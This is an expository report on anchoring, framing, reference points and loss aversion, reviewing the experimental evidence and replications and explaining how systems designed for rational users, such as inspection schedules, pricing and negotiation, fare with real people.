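# Anchoring, framing and other departures from rational choice, and how systems designed for rational users perform with real people

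## What rational choice requires, and where a system relies on it

In economics and much of philosophy, rational choice theory is the standard account of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain, lie in the future or depend on what other people do. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have shown that people's choices differ from it in regular ways. People's estimates drift towards irrelevant numbers, their choices change with the wording of the options, they feel a loss more than a gain of the same size, and they favour immediate rewards. This matters in practice because many systems that inform, advise, bargain with or inspect people contain a forecast of what those people will do, and designers often take that forecast straight from the theory.

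In this report, rational choice means following four rules. Someone who follows all four is the *rational benchmark*. A *departure* is a systematic difference between what people do and what the benchmark would do.

### The four rules

The first rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much a person prefers an outcome, and the expected utility of an act A is the average utility of its possible outcomes o, each weighted by its probability if the person does A:

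EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the rational choice is to carry it. Now suppose the utilities are 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting soaked and 8 for staying dry without it. The outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Utilities therefore have to record how much better one outcome is than another, not just their order. They also differ from sums of money. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man, but not a pauper, can sensibly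 pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000.

Bayes's rule governs beliefs. The probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose 20 in every 100 refurbished laptops have a faulty battery, and a quick test flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 laptops, the test flags 18 faulty and 8 sound, so a buyer whose laptop is flagged should raise their estimate of the chance of a fault from 20% to 18/26, or about 69%. A poor test that flags 60% of the faulty laptops and 40% of the sound ones would flag 12 and 32, and the buyer should raise the estimate only to about 27%. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people adjust their estimates too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and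 in data from betting and financial markets. A designer therefore cannot fix both errors with a correction in a single direction.

For rewards at different dates the rule is exponential discounting. The value today of a stream of consumption c is

U_t = Σ (1 / (1 + ρ))^k × u(c_{t+k})

where k counts the periods of waiting and ρ is the discount rate. At 10% a year, a benefit one year off counts for 91% of its full value, and one two years off for 83%. Each further year shrinks the value by the same factor, so pushing two dated rewards back by the same delay never changes which one is better. Someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days must also prefer $110 tomorrow to $100 today. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the formula in 1937. As Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, recount, Samuelson disowned it both as a guide to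 welfare and as a description of behaviour, and economists took it up for both uses anyway.

The last rule is so basic that theorists seldom write it down. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call it invariance, meaning that two descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same choice. They illustrate it with a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read how many patients out of 100 were alive at each stage, and the other read the equivalent figures for deaths. Among the 247 people who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, which carries no risk of death during treatment, compared with 44% of the 336 who read about deaths. The wording affected experienced physicians no less than patients.

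### A standard and a forecast

These rules can serve as a standard of good choice or as a prediction of what people will do, and they can succeed as one and fail as the other. The case for the standard rests on argument. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to trade C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and end up with C again and less money. No experiment refutes this argument, but the argument is not evidence that people's preferences never form such a cycle.

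The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out four challenges to expected utility as the standard of rational choice: unbounded value, goods with no common scale, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, describe the further task of helping people who want to choose rationally but fall short. Advice systems do this, and they need the standard to decide what to recommend and a separate forecast of what the person will do on hearing it.

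Economists had reasons to use the standard of rational choice to predict behavior. They argued that people have goals and learn from experience, that incentives make people more careful, and that competition weeds out those who choose badly. Tversky and Kahneman accept that each of these sometimes works but deny that any works everywhere. Incentives help when an error comes from haste or inattention, but do little when it comes from a mistaken intuition. Learning needs prompt and accurate feedback, which managers and politicians rarely get. Errors can persist even under keen competition. At the racetrack, they report, bets on the winner are priced efficiently, but bets on a horse to finish in the first two or three are not. They also concede a point that matters to designers, which is that nearly everyone follows a rule of rational choice when it is plain how the rule applies, and violations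 occur when the presentation hides this.

The rules of rational choice govern how a person's preferences and beliefs fit together and leave open what the person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes this as a minimal account of rationality. Someone who gives away a fortune, or who would pay a lot to avoid a short flight, may satisfy every rule. People also make mistakes, such as misreading a figure or pressing the wrong button. These mistakes vary in direction, whereas a departure from rational choice pushes many people the same way and does not average out as the number of users grows. In the cancer study, mistakes and tastes, such as a preference for surgery, should have been much the same in both groups, so the gap of 26 percentage points when only the wording differed points to a departure.

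For choices over time, it is still unclear whether impatience that breaks the discounting formula is an error or a taste. Frederick and colleagues note that people who break the formula often see no mistake when someone points it out, unlike many who break the rules for risk. A forecast has to allow for this impatience either way.

### Best response and equilibrium

When the outcome also depends on what other people do, a rational player chooses a *best response*, the action with the highest expected utility given the player's beliefs about the world and about what the other players will do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

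This example uses an invented bus company and one passenger. A ticket costs $3. Checking a passenger costs the company $5 in staff time. A passenger who is checked and has no ticket pays a $30 fine to the city. Each cell gives the company's result first and the passenger's second, in dollars.

| | Passenger buys a ticket | Passenger rides free |
|---|---|---|
| Company checks | −2, −3 | −5, −30 |
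| Company does not check | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

The company saves $5 by not checking, whatever the passenger does. If the company never checks, the passenger does best by riding without a ticket. The Nash equilibrium is therefore no checks and no ticket, and the company earns nothing.

The company can do better by moving first. Suppose it publicly commits to checking a fixed share x of passengers. A ticket costs $3 and riding free costs $30 × x on average, so a passenger who minimizes expected cost buys a ticket whenever x is above 10%. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds.

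### How a designer uses the benchmark

The company's problem has the same form as many others. A designer lists the policies it could adopt, works out for each one what the user's best response would be, and picks the policy whose predicted result is best for the designer. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, write the procedure as

x* = argmax over x of [ max over j in BR(x) of u_l(x, j) ]

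where x is the leader's policy, u_l is the leader's utility and BR(x) is the set of the follower's best responses to x. The inner maximum records a convention: when the follower has several equally good replies, the designer assumes the one it likes best. The policy may be a patrol schedule, a price, an opening offer in a negotiation, a contract, or a choice of what information to reveal (the field of Bayesian persuasion). Any message, offer or policy computed in this way is an *equilibrium design*.

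If real users do not respond as BR(x) predicts, the designer will get the wrong answer, even with exactly correct payoffs of their own and a flawless search for the best policy.

The bus company's computed best policy is to check exactly 10% of passengers and earn $2.50 from each. At that rate a passenger is indifferent between paying and riding free, so the company can check 10.1% instead, which costs half a cent more per passenger and makes paying the better choice. A passenger who still rides free loses only about three cents on average compared with paying, but the company loses the $3 fare. If passengers perceive the rate as four fifths of what it is, 10.1% feels like about 8%, so they all ride free and the company loses 50 cents on each. Checking 15% would have earned $2.25 from each of them. If they had overestimated the rate instead, checking 10.1% would still have earned about $2.50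 from each.

A departure from rational choice does harm only when it changes what users do under the chosen policy, or when allowing for it would have led to a better policy. But there is a general reason to expect harm in randomised designs. In these designs a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The search for the best policy pushes towards the point where the follower is about to switch to another response, because the leader gains most there. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that if the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is unique, and either it involves no randomising or the follower has another equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. They note that designers have used such models for airport security, air marshal schedules, coast guard patrols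 and fare inspection.

A small margin, like the extra 0.1%, breaks a tie but doesn't protect against a follower who makes small mistakes. Gan and colleagues propose planning for the reply that is worst for the leader among all those that cost the follower less than some amount δ. With δ at $1.50, the bus company would check 15%. A designer can also use a more specific *user model*, which is the description of behaviour that replaces the benchmark. Examples are a noisy response rule, under which people choose better options more often but not always, and prospect theory, under which people judge outcomes as gains and losses.

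Some systems assume rational choice without anyone having stated the assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces it through AI research, where systems that infer people's preferences from their behaviour commonly treat that behaviour as approximately maximising expected utility. Language models can pick up a similar assumption in training. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems about gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with simply taking the gamble that pays most on average. The correlation for people's real choices was 0.48. Later models predict people better, and *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans* (2026) reports progress both with and without special prompting. Liu and colleagues also found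 that people read one another's choices as if they were rational, so a designer's intuition is a poor check on a model's predictions. That finding may stay true for longer than the results about models.

### How researchers measure departures

How large are the departures, and which of them hold up on current evidence? And what do they cost a design that ignores them?

Researchers mostly answer the first question in *effect sizes*. An effect size (Cohen's d, or the nearly identical Hedges' g) is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.43 means that about 67% of the treated group score above the average untreated person. At d = 0.04 the figure is 52%, close to the 50% expected with no effect. A *meta-analysis* pools the effect sizes from many studies and gives more weight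 to the more precise ones. *Publication bias* makes the pooled average too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none.

Correcting for publication bias can drastically reduce an estimated effect. A 2022 meta-analysis of nudges (changes in how a choice is laid out) found an average effect of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and got 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, they got 0.11.

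Statistical corrections also have limits. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of 15 psychology topics in which the average effect in meta-analyses was nearly three times the effect found in large replications, which many laboratories ran to a plan fixed in advance. Three standard corrections did not close the gap. Where such a replication exists, it deserves more weight than the pooled literature. A single study deserves less weight than either. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 published positive findings held up when other researchers repeated the work.

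Maier and colleagues found signs of real variation between nudges in every domain except finance, so some may work well even if the typical one does almost nothing. A designer deciding on one screen needs to know the effect of that screen, and the pooled average is only a starting guess.

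## Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical judgements to move towards a number they have just encountered. In the standard experiment, participants first say whether some quantity is larger or smaller than a given number, the anchor, and then estimate the quantity. One group gets a low anchor and another a high one, and the gap between their estimates measures the effect.

In the best-known version, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. It stopped at 10 for some groups and at 65 for others. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not narrow the gap.

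### When a number should matter

This result departs from rational choice because, under Bayes's rule, a number should change an estimate only if it was more likely to turn up under some answers than under others. The wheel is as likely to stop at 65 when the true percentage is 20 as when it is 60, so seeing 65 should not change the estimate.

Many of the numbers people see before making a judgement are informative. Better houses usually have higher asking prices, and good forecasts are usually higher when the outcome will be higher. A rational person would also move their estimate towards such numbers, so only movement beyond what the evidence justifies counts as a departure from rational choice. Researchers use "anchoring" for both the justified and the excess movement, so a pooled effect size from this literature usually includes some sensible learning.

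Incidental anchoring occurs when a number influences people's judgment even though nobody asked them to compare it with anything. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in Economics*, mention an experiment in which participants valued an average meal at a restaurant called either Studio 17 or Studio 97. A strong effect would be a problem for designers, because most screens contain many unrelated numbers, but the evidence for incidental anchoring is much weaker than the evidence for anchors that people have to consider.

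### How strong the effect is on estimates

The best evidence that anchoring is real comes from Many Labs, a project that ran the same set of short experiments on 36 samples totalling 6,344 people. Twenty-five of the samples came from the United States and eleven from other countries, and nine of the 36 took part online. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) used four estimation questions from a 1995 study by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman, but dropped the comparative question that preceded each estimate. Participants instead read a true statement, such as that Chicago has more than 200,000 people or that it has fewer than 5 million, and then gave their estimate.

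| Quantity | Low anchor | High anchor | Mean estimate, low anchor | Mean estimate, high anchor | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | over 100 | under 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 0.47 |
| Population of Chicago | over 200,000 | under 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 0.41 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | over 2,000 | under 45,500 | 11,800 | 34,500 | 0.52 |
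| San Francisco to New York (miles) | over 1,500 | under 6,000 | 2,850 | 3,990 | 0.25 |

The anchoring index in the last column is the gap between the two estimates divided by the gap between the two anchors. It would be 0 if people ignored the anchor and 1 if they copied it. Jacowitz and Kahneman computed it from medians, but these figures use means. The anchor had the least effect on estimates of the distance across the United States, probably because people have a better idea of it than of the number of births. Country and setting made little difference.

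These effects were larger than in 1995 when measured in standard deviations, although the raw gap between the groups was smaller on all four questions. The two effect sizes are not comparable, because the 1995 figure was an average over 15 questions in an experiment with a different design.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in *Management Science*, pools 2,601 effect sizes and finds an average of g = 0.825, with an interval from 0.765 to 0.884. If people's estimates followed a bell curve, about 80% of those who saw the high anchor would give a higher figure than the average person who saw the low one. The average effect stays large after corrections for publication bias, whereas a similar correction removed nearly all of the average effect of nudges.

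But the average covers very different situations. About 94% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The effect shrinks or vanishes when the number is incidental, when it measures something different from what the question asks about (such as a weight before a question about length), or when participants know that it is random. It also shrinks when researchers warn people about it or otherwise try to correct for it.

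The pooled studies that paid for accuracy found smaller anchoring effects, but they also differ from the other studies in many ways. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the same paper, adds a preregistered experiment on 1,968 people that tested several of these conditions directly. Knowledge and a mismatch of dimensions mattered, while incentives did not. The experiment is better evidence about incentives than the pooled comparison, and it agrees with Tversky and Kahneman's result with their wheel. Designers should not expect users to resist an anchor just because money is at stake.

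Designers cannot reliably identify which users are prone to anchoring. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that the usual scores of individual susceptibility are too noisy to rely on. A user model can include an anchor's average effect on a group, but individual scores would add mostly noise.

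### Why it happens

There are four main explanations, and they make different predictions.

*Insufficient adjustment* is the oldest explanation of anchoring. A person starts at the anchor, moves away from it in steps, and stops at the first value that seems plausible. Because a range of values is plausible, someone who starts below the range stops near the bottom of it, and someone who starts above it stops near the top. If this is right, people with less time should end up closer to the anchor.

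In the second, *selective accessibility*, a person first considers whether the answer might equal the anchor and recalls facts that fit. Those facts are still in mind when the person makes the estimate. Someone who has wondered whether a house is worth $750,000, for example, has just thought about its large garden and oak floors. If this is right, the effect should be specific to the question, and there is some evidence that it is. In a 1997 experiment by Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler, an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate shifted estimates of its height far more than estimates of its width.

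According to the theory of *scale distortion*, an anchor changes how large other numbers seem, not what people believe about the object. After a person has thought about 15 pounds, 1,000 pounds seems enormous, so they give a lower figure for a giraffe's weight while picturing the same giraffe. The theory predicts that an estimate for one object should pull the estimate for a quite different object toward it if both use the same scale.

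*Extremeness aversion* is the most recent. People who are unsure avoid answers that feel extreme, and an anchor makes distant answers feel extreme.

In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (*Meta-Psychology*, 2025), Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested the prediction that time pressure strengthens anchoring in four preregistered experiments with 898 people. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below an anchor. Half of them had about two minutes for thirty rivers. High anchors produced estimates about 1,570 km longer than low anchors. The gap was 1,629 km for people under time pressure and 1,507 km for the rest, a difference well within chance. The fourth experiment gave some people seven seconds per question, and time again made no difference to the strength of the anchor. Pooled over all four experiments, the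 correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02.

In one of the other two experiments, people marked distances between cities on a line, and the anchor pushed their answers away from it. Raising the anchor by 100 km lowered the estimates by about 56 km. In the other, people chose between two numbers instead of typing one, and the anchor had no reliable effect. Anchoring thus seems to depend a good deal on how people give their answer, and a result for a text box may not carry over to a slider.

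These tests have weaknesses. In the line experiment, everyone had two seconds to respond, regardless of how much time they had been given to think, and the two-option experiment had 60 participants instead of the planned 100. A defender of the theory could also argue that adjustment takes less than a second. Röseler and colleagues think this unlikely, since people can report their steps one by one when asked. They want to keep the idea of adjustment but drop the assumption that it runs in one direction, because a person may overshoot and come back.

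The main evidence for extremeness aversion is *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), which reports seven studies with 5,279 people. In one, participants predicted the total score of basketball games after seeing an expert's prediction. The last digit of their phone number determined the most they could move from the expert's prediction, between 6 and 15 points. Of those limited to 6 points, 44% moved the full 6, while 57% of those limited to 15 moved at least 6. Under the insufficient adjustment theory, a limit that people know to be arbitrary should not affect where they stop. Scale distortion could explain the result if people had anchored on the ends of the permitted range, so the next study showed everyone the same row of numbers and only removed the buttons under the forbidden ones. The effect remained. The difference is modest, though, and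 it adds one cause of anchoring without ruling out others.

Selective accessibility has fared worse, as other researchers have failed to reproduce one of its key results. None of these theories explains all the findings, though several may be partly right. As a result, there is not yet a general formula that a system could use to predict how an anchor will affect its users.

### Prices

People's estimates of a mountain's height can be checked against its actual height, but the only standard for judging what a buyer will pay is what the item is worth to that buyer. If an arbitrary number can change that worth, expected utility theory lacks the stable valuation it needs as an input.

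Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, reported that an arbitrary number can influence how much people are willing to pay. They offered 55 business students products such as wine, chocolates and computer equipment, worth between $10 and $100 according to their later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*. For each product, students said whether they would pay a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number, and then named the most they would pay. The experimenters drew a price at random, and students whose stated maximum was above it bought the product at the price drawn. Students did best by answering honestly, because their stated maximum determined whether they bought the product but not how much they paid. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the lowest digits would pay about $16 on average, and the fifth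 with the highest digits about $56.

Whatever level they started from, the students still put a higher price on the better version of a product than on the worse one. Ariely and colleagues called this combination coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the differences between a person's valuations make sense but their overall level is partly accidental. An economist who saw only the differences could easily conclude that they came from stable preferences.

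Later researchers had trouble getting the same result. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis rolled two dice in front of 79 students instead of using Social Security numbers, asked for selling prices, and found no anchoring effect. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) report in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* that anchors generally have robust effects on factual estimates but inconsistent effects on what people would pay.

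Li, Maniadis and Sedikides pooled 53 studies of prices from 24 articles. Maniadis had also worked on one of the failed replications. The average correlation between the anchor and the stated price was 0.27, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.34, and it was generally lower in more recent studies. The correlation was 0.21 when participants knew the anchor was random and 0.42 when the anchor had some bearing on the product, such as a price somebody else had paid. The anchor moved selling prices less than buying prices once the analysis allowed for other features of the studies. Financial incentives made no clear difference either.

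The sharpest challenge to the evidence on anchoring comes from *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects* (Li, Weigel and colleagues, 2025). They repeated an experiment in which an anchor had raised participants' bids by 31%, and increased its statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, from 46% to 96%. In the repeat, the anchor raised bids by 3.4%, with an interval from −3.4% to 10%. Li and colleagues estimate that studies in this literature routinely have power of no more than 30%.

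Studies with low statistical power often miss real effects and exaggerate those they detect. Suppose a study is so small that only a rise of 25% or more would be statistically significant, and the true rise is 5%. Most such studies will find no significant rise, and any that do will overstate it at least fivefold. Publication bias then fills the literature with large effects, and a careful replication will find a small one.

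These results are weaker than the strong effects in Many Labs partly because people know more about the things being priced. Hardly anyone has a firm idea of how many babies are born each day, but most shoppers have bought chocolate. The source of the number also matters, since the price studies that found the smallest effects tended to use numbers that were plainly random. The rest of the difference comes from small studies exaggerating effects, which has probably inflated the pooled average for prices too. If the standard deviation of bids is about half the average bid, a correlation of 0.21 between a high or low anchor and the bid implies a rise of roughly 20%, twice the top of the interval that Li, Weigel and colleagues found. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found no significant sign of publication bias in a formal test, although their plot of the results did lack small studies with small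 effects. One replication of one design cannot settle the average for all prices, but it does make it unwise to build a pricing system that relies on a random number changing what people pay by a third.

### First offers

In a negotiation, the opening offer is an anchor set by someone who wants to influence the price. A rational negotiator would respond only to the information it reveals, such as how badly the seller needs the money. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, pooled 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Negotiators who made the first offer did better than those who waited (g = 0.42), and ambitious first offers led to better agreements than moderate ones (g = 1.14). The correlation between the size of the first offer and the final price was 0.62.

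Some of that correlation would exist even if both bargainers were perfectly rational. Buyers do not pay more than the asking price, so a seller who opens low caps the final price. The 1.14 also excludes negotiations that ended without a deal, since they have no final price. Ambitious offers led to fewer deals (g = −0.42) and left the other side feeling worse about the negotiation (g = −0.40).

An effect of −0.42 on a yes-or-no outcome corresponds to roughly doubled odds of failure. If one in ten moderate openings ends without a deal, about one in five ambitious ones would. A seller who could get $80 elsewhere and expects to sell for $100 after a moderate opening has an expected gain of 0.9 × $20 = $18. To match that with an ambitious opening, the seller must gain $22.50 when the deal goes through, since 0.8 × $22.50 = $18. The price must therefore rise from $100 to at least $102.50 for the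 ambitious opening to be worthwhile. That is a small increase if the estimates are right, but the estimate for failed deals is based on only 13 effects, and the calculation ignores any later business with the same buyer.

As the number of issues in a negotiation grows, both the gains and the harms of an opening offer get smaller. With several issues, the offer can also reveal that both sides want the same thing on one of them. The other side can then pretend to disagree on that issue and ask for something in return for giving way.

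Petrowsky and colleagues also ran two preregistered experiments with 2,121 people, one on price alone and one with several issues. Selective accessibility accounted for the link between the opening offer and the counteroffer, and anger accounted for the broken-off negotiations. The first finding fits poorly with the failed replications of the memory theory. The analysis shows that anchor-consistent thoughts accompany higher counteroffers, but not whether the thoughts cause them.

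### Damages and sentences

Courts must turn judgements about harm or guilt into numbers, often with little guidance on the scale. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The effect was d = 0.58 in studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, and d = 0.91 in studies without such a control group. They found some signs of publication bias, so both figures may be too high.

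The anchors in these studies include the plaintiff's demand, a legal cap on damages, a figure in evidence the court had ruled inadmissible, and an award in a similar case on a television show. In criminal cases, the prison term a prosecutor asked for influenced the sentences participants chose, and so did a suggestion from a journalist or an IT student. Professional judges took part in some of these experiments. There is preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the anchor's relevance affect how much the anchor influences decisions.

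One model of punitive damages (awards meant to punish) explains why courts might be vulnerable to anchoring. Jurors agree fairly well on how outrageous an act was and how severely to punish it, but they have to express that severity in dollars, on a scale with no upper limit. Any figure mentioned in court can then serve as a guide. A scale with fixed points would reduce the problem.

Researchers disagree about whether a plaintiff can lower an award by demanding too much. In some experiments, an absurdly high demand damaged the plaintiff's credibility and reduced the award. In others, awards kept rising with the demand, even at extreme values. The answer would affect the design of damages calculators and of systems that suggest settlements.

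### Is it reasonable to follow an anchor?

Some critics doubt that anchoring is a mistake, because people seldom ask pointless questions. Someone who asks whether a river is longer than 2,000 miles has probably picked the number for a reason, so a listener who knows little about rivers should treat it as evidence. In the 1995 study, students who saw no anchor gave a median of 800 miles for the length of the Mississippi. The median was 300 after an anchor of 70 miles and 1,500 after an anchor of 2,000. The river is about 2,340 miles long, so the high anchor brought the median closer to the true length.

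The pooled evidence supports this argument. Anchors with some relevance to a product correlated about twice as strongly with prices as random numbers did. Anchoring effects are also larger when people know less. Bayes's rule implies this if people treat an anchor as a hint, because evidence should change a weak prior belief more than a strong one.

But the hint has to come from the choice of number, because the literal content of the statements in Many Labs should have moved estimates the other way. A participant who reads that Chicago has more than 200,000 people can rule out every smaller figure, which can only raise the average estimate, while reading that it has fewer than 5 million can only lower it. The low-anchor group should therefore have given higher estimates, but its mean was about a third of the other group's. Participants could have been reasoning well only if they assumed that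 whoever wrote the statement had chosen a number fairly near the truth, which is a fair assumption in conversation but one the experimenters had violated.

The assumption does not explain anchoring when people can see that the number is random. Tversky and Kahneman's participants watched the wheel spin. In the price studies, the correlation for random numbers was small, at 0.21, but its interval of 0.14 to 0.27 excludes zero. Participants in the sentencing experiments moved towards a prosecutor's demand even when they knew that chance had produced it.

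The courtroom provides a more direct test. If jurors treated a large demand as evidence of a serious injury, a larger demand should make them think the injury was worse. Bystranowski and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein in which larger demands raised the awards but did not change how serious participants thought the harm was. This result is hard to explain as learning from the demand and is roughly what scale distortion would predict.

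Anchoring probably reflects both inference and error. In the price studies, a plainly random number has about half the effect of a relevant anchor. This estimate is rough because it compares different studies with different products and participants, and larger replications have lowered estimates more for random anchors than for relevant ones.

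## Reference points and loss aversion

A salary of $60,000 is a rise for someone who earned $55,000 last year and a cut for someone who earned $65,000. Under expected utility theory, the two should value the salary equally if they have the same wealth and tastes, whatever they earned before. In *prospect theory*, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, people instead count outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, and a loss weighs more than an equal gain.

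Expected utility theory has trouble even with small bets. A person with $50,000 whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, as Bernoulli proposed, should accept a coin flip that may lose $100 if the possible win is more than $100.20. Many people ask for far more. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that a stronger general dislike of risk does not explain this. Under expected utility, anyone who would turn down a flip to lose $100 or win $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down a flip to lose $1,000 or win any sum, however large, and nobody is that cautious.

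### Prospect theory

Prospect theory replaces utility with a value function v, where x is the change from the reference point:

v(x) = x^α if x is a gain

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^β if x is a loss

Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates in 1992 were 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ (lambda), which measures *loss aversion*. A λ of 1 means that losses and gains count equally, and an exponent below 1 means that each further dollar matters less than the one before. With these estimates, a gain of $100 has a value of 57.5, a gain of $200 a value of 105.9 (less than double), and a loss of $100 a value of −129.5.

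The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. The 1992 formula is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 10% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.19, and a 90% chance gets only 0.71. People behave as if unlikely events were likelier than they are and likely events less likely.

The two functions together produce the *fourfold pattern*. The table shows the sure amount equal in value to each of four gambles on $25, calculated from the 1992 figures.

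| | 10% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $25 | worth $3.70 (average win $2.50) | worth $16.99 (average win $22.50) |
| Losing $25 | would pay $3.34 to escape (average loss $2.50) | would pay $18.71 to escape (average loss $22.50) |

People with these parameters seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. The same person may therefore buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

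Lambda affects none of the figures in the table because it cancels out when a gamble contains only gains or only losses. It matters when a gamble mixes the two. Suppose a coin flip wins G dollars on heads and loses $100 on tails, and the person gives both outcomes equal weight. The flip is just acceptable when G^0.88 = λ × 100^0.88.

| Lambda | Win needed, exponent 0.88 | Win needed if value rises in a straight line |
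|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 1.3 | $135 | $130 |
| 2 | $220 | $200 |

A firm might offer its sales staff a contract that pays them $150 if they hit a target and takes $100 from them if they miss it, with even odds of each. Staff with a lambda of 1.3 would sign, but staff with a lambda of 2 would refuse. Researchers disagree over almost exactly this range of values.

### What people count as a loss

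These calculations require a reference point, the outcome that counts as zero. The simplest candidate is the status quo, meaning what the person has now. Botond Kőszegi and Rabin proposed in 2006 that the reference point is what the person recently expected, assuming those expectations were rational. A third candidate is a goal. Marathon finishing times bunch just under round numbers such as four hours, as if runners count missing the mark by a minute as a loss.

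The same outcome can be a gain or a loss, depending on the reference point. An employee who expected a $1,000 bonus and hoped to clear a $700 debt with it might receive $800. That is a gain of $800 relative to the status quo, a loss of $200 relative to the expectation, and a gain of $100 relative to the goal.

A theory that leaves the reference point open is hard to refute, because a researcher can usually find one that fits after seeing the data. Studies of New York taxi drivers are the standard example. Colin Camerer and colleagues reported in 1997 that drivers tended to work fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour, as if they went home on reaching a daily income target. Henry Farber, using far more trip records, found in 2015 that drivers mostly work longer when earnings are higher. Kőszegi and Rabin's version can accommodate either result. A driver who expects a good day has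 a high reference point and keeps driving, while one who has an unexpectedly good morning is already ahead and stops early. Researchers can test the theory only if they fix the reference point in advance, or deliberately change people's expectations and observe the response. A system designer also needs evidence about the reference point of the particular users, since a wrong guess can turn a predicted gain into a loss.

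The best-known case without any risk is the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. In an experiment that Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990, some students received a coffee mug and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Others, the choosers, received nothing and said at each price whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash, so a rational person would give the same answer in either role. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. If giving up a mug is a loss and receiving one is a gain, a lambda a little above 2 accounts for the gap.

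The endowment effect may have causes other than loss aversion. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found in 2005 that the gap between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared once participants had training, paid practice and anonymity, which suggests that some people misunderstood the task or were bargaining out of habit. If loss aversion were the cause, people with a large endowment effect should also avoid risky losses. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, found only a weak link between the two, and they observed the endowment effect without any loss aversion.

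### How strong loss aversion is

The patterns of choice that inspired prospect theory are easy to reproduce. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put the original 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with the sums adjusted to current money. The results held for 94% of the questions, although the effects were often smaller. This is good evidence that people depart from expected utility in the directions Kahneman and Tversky described, but much weaker evidence about the size of lambda.

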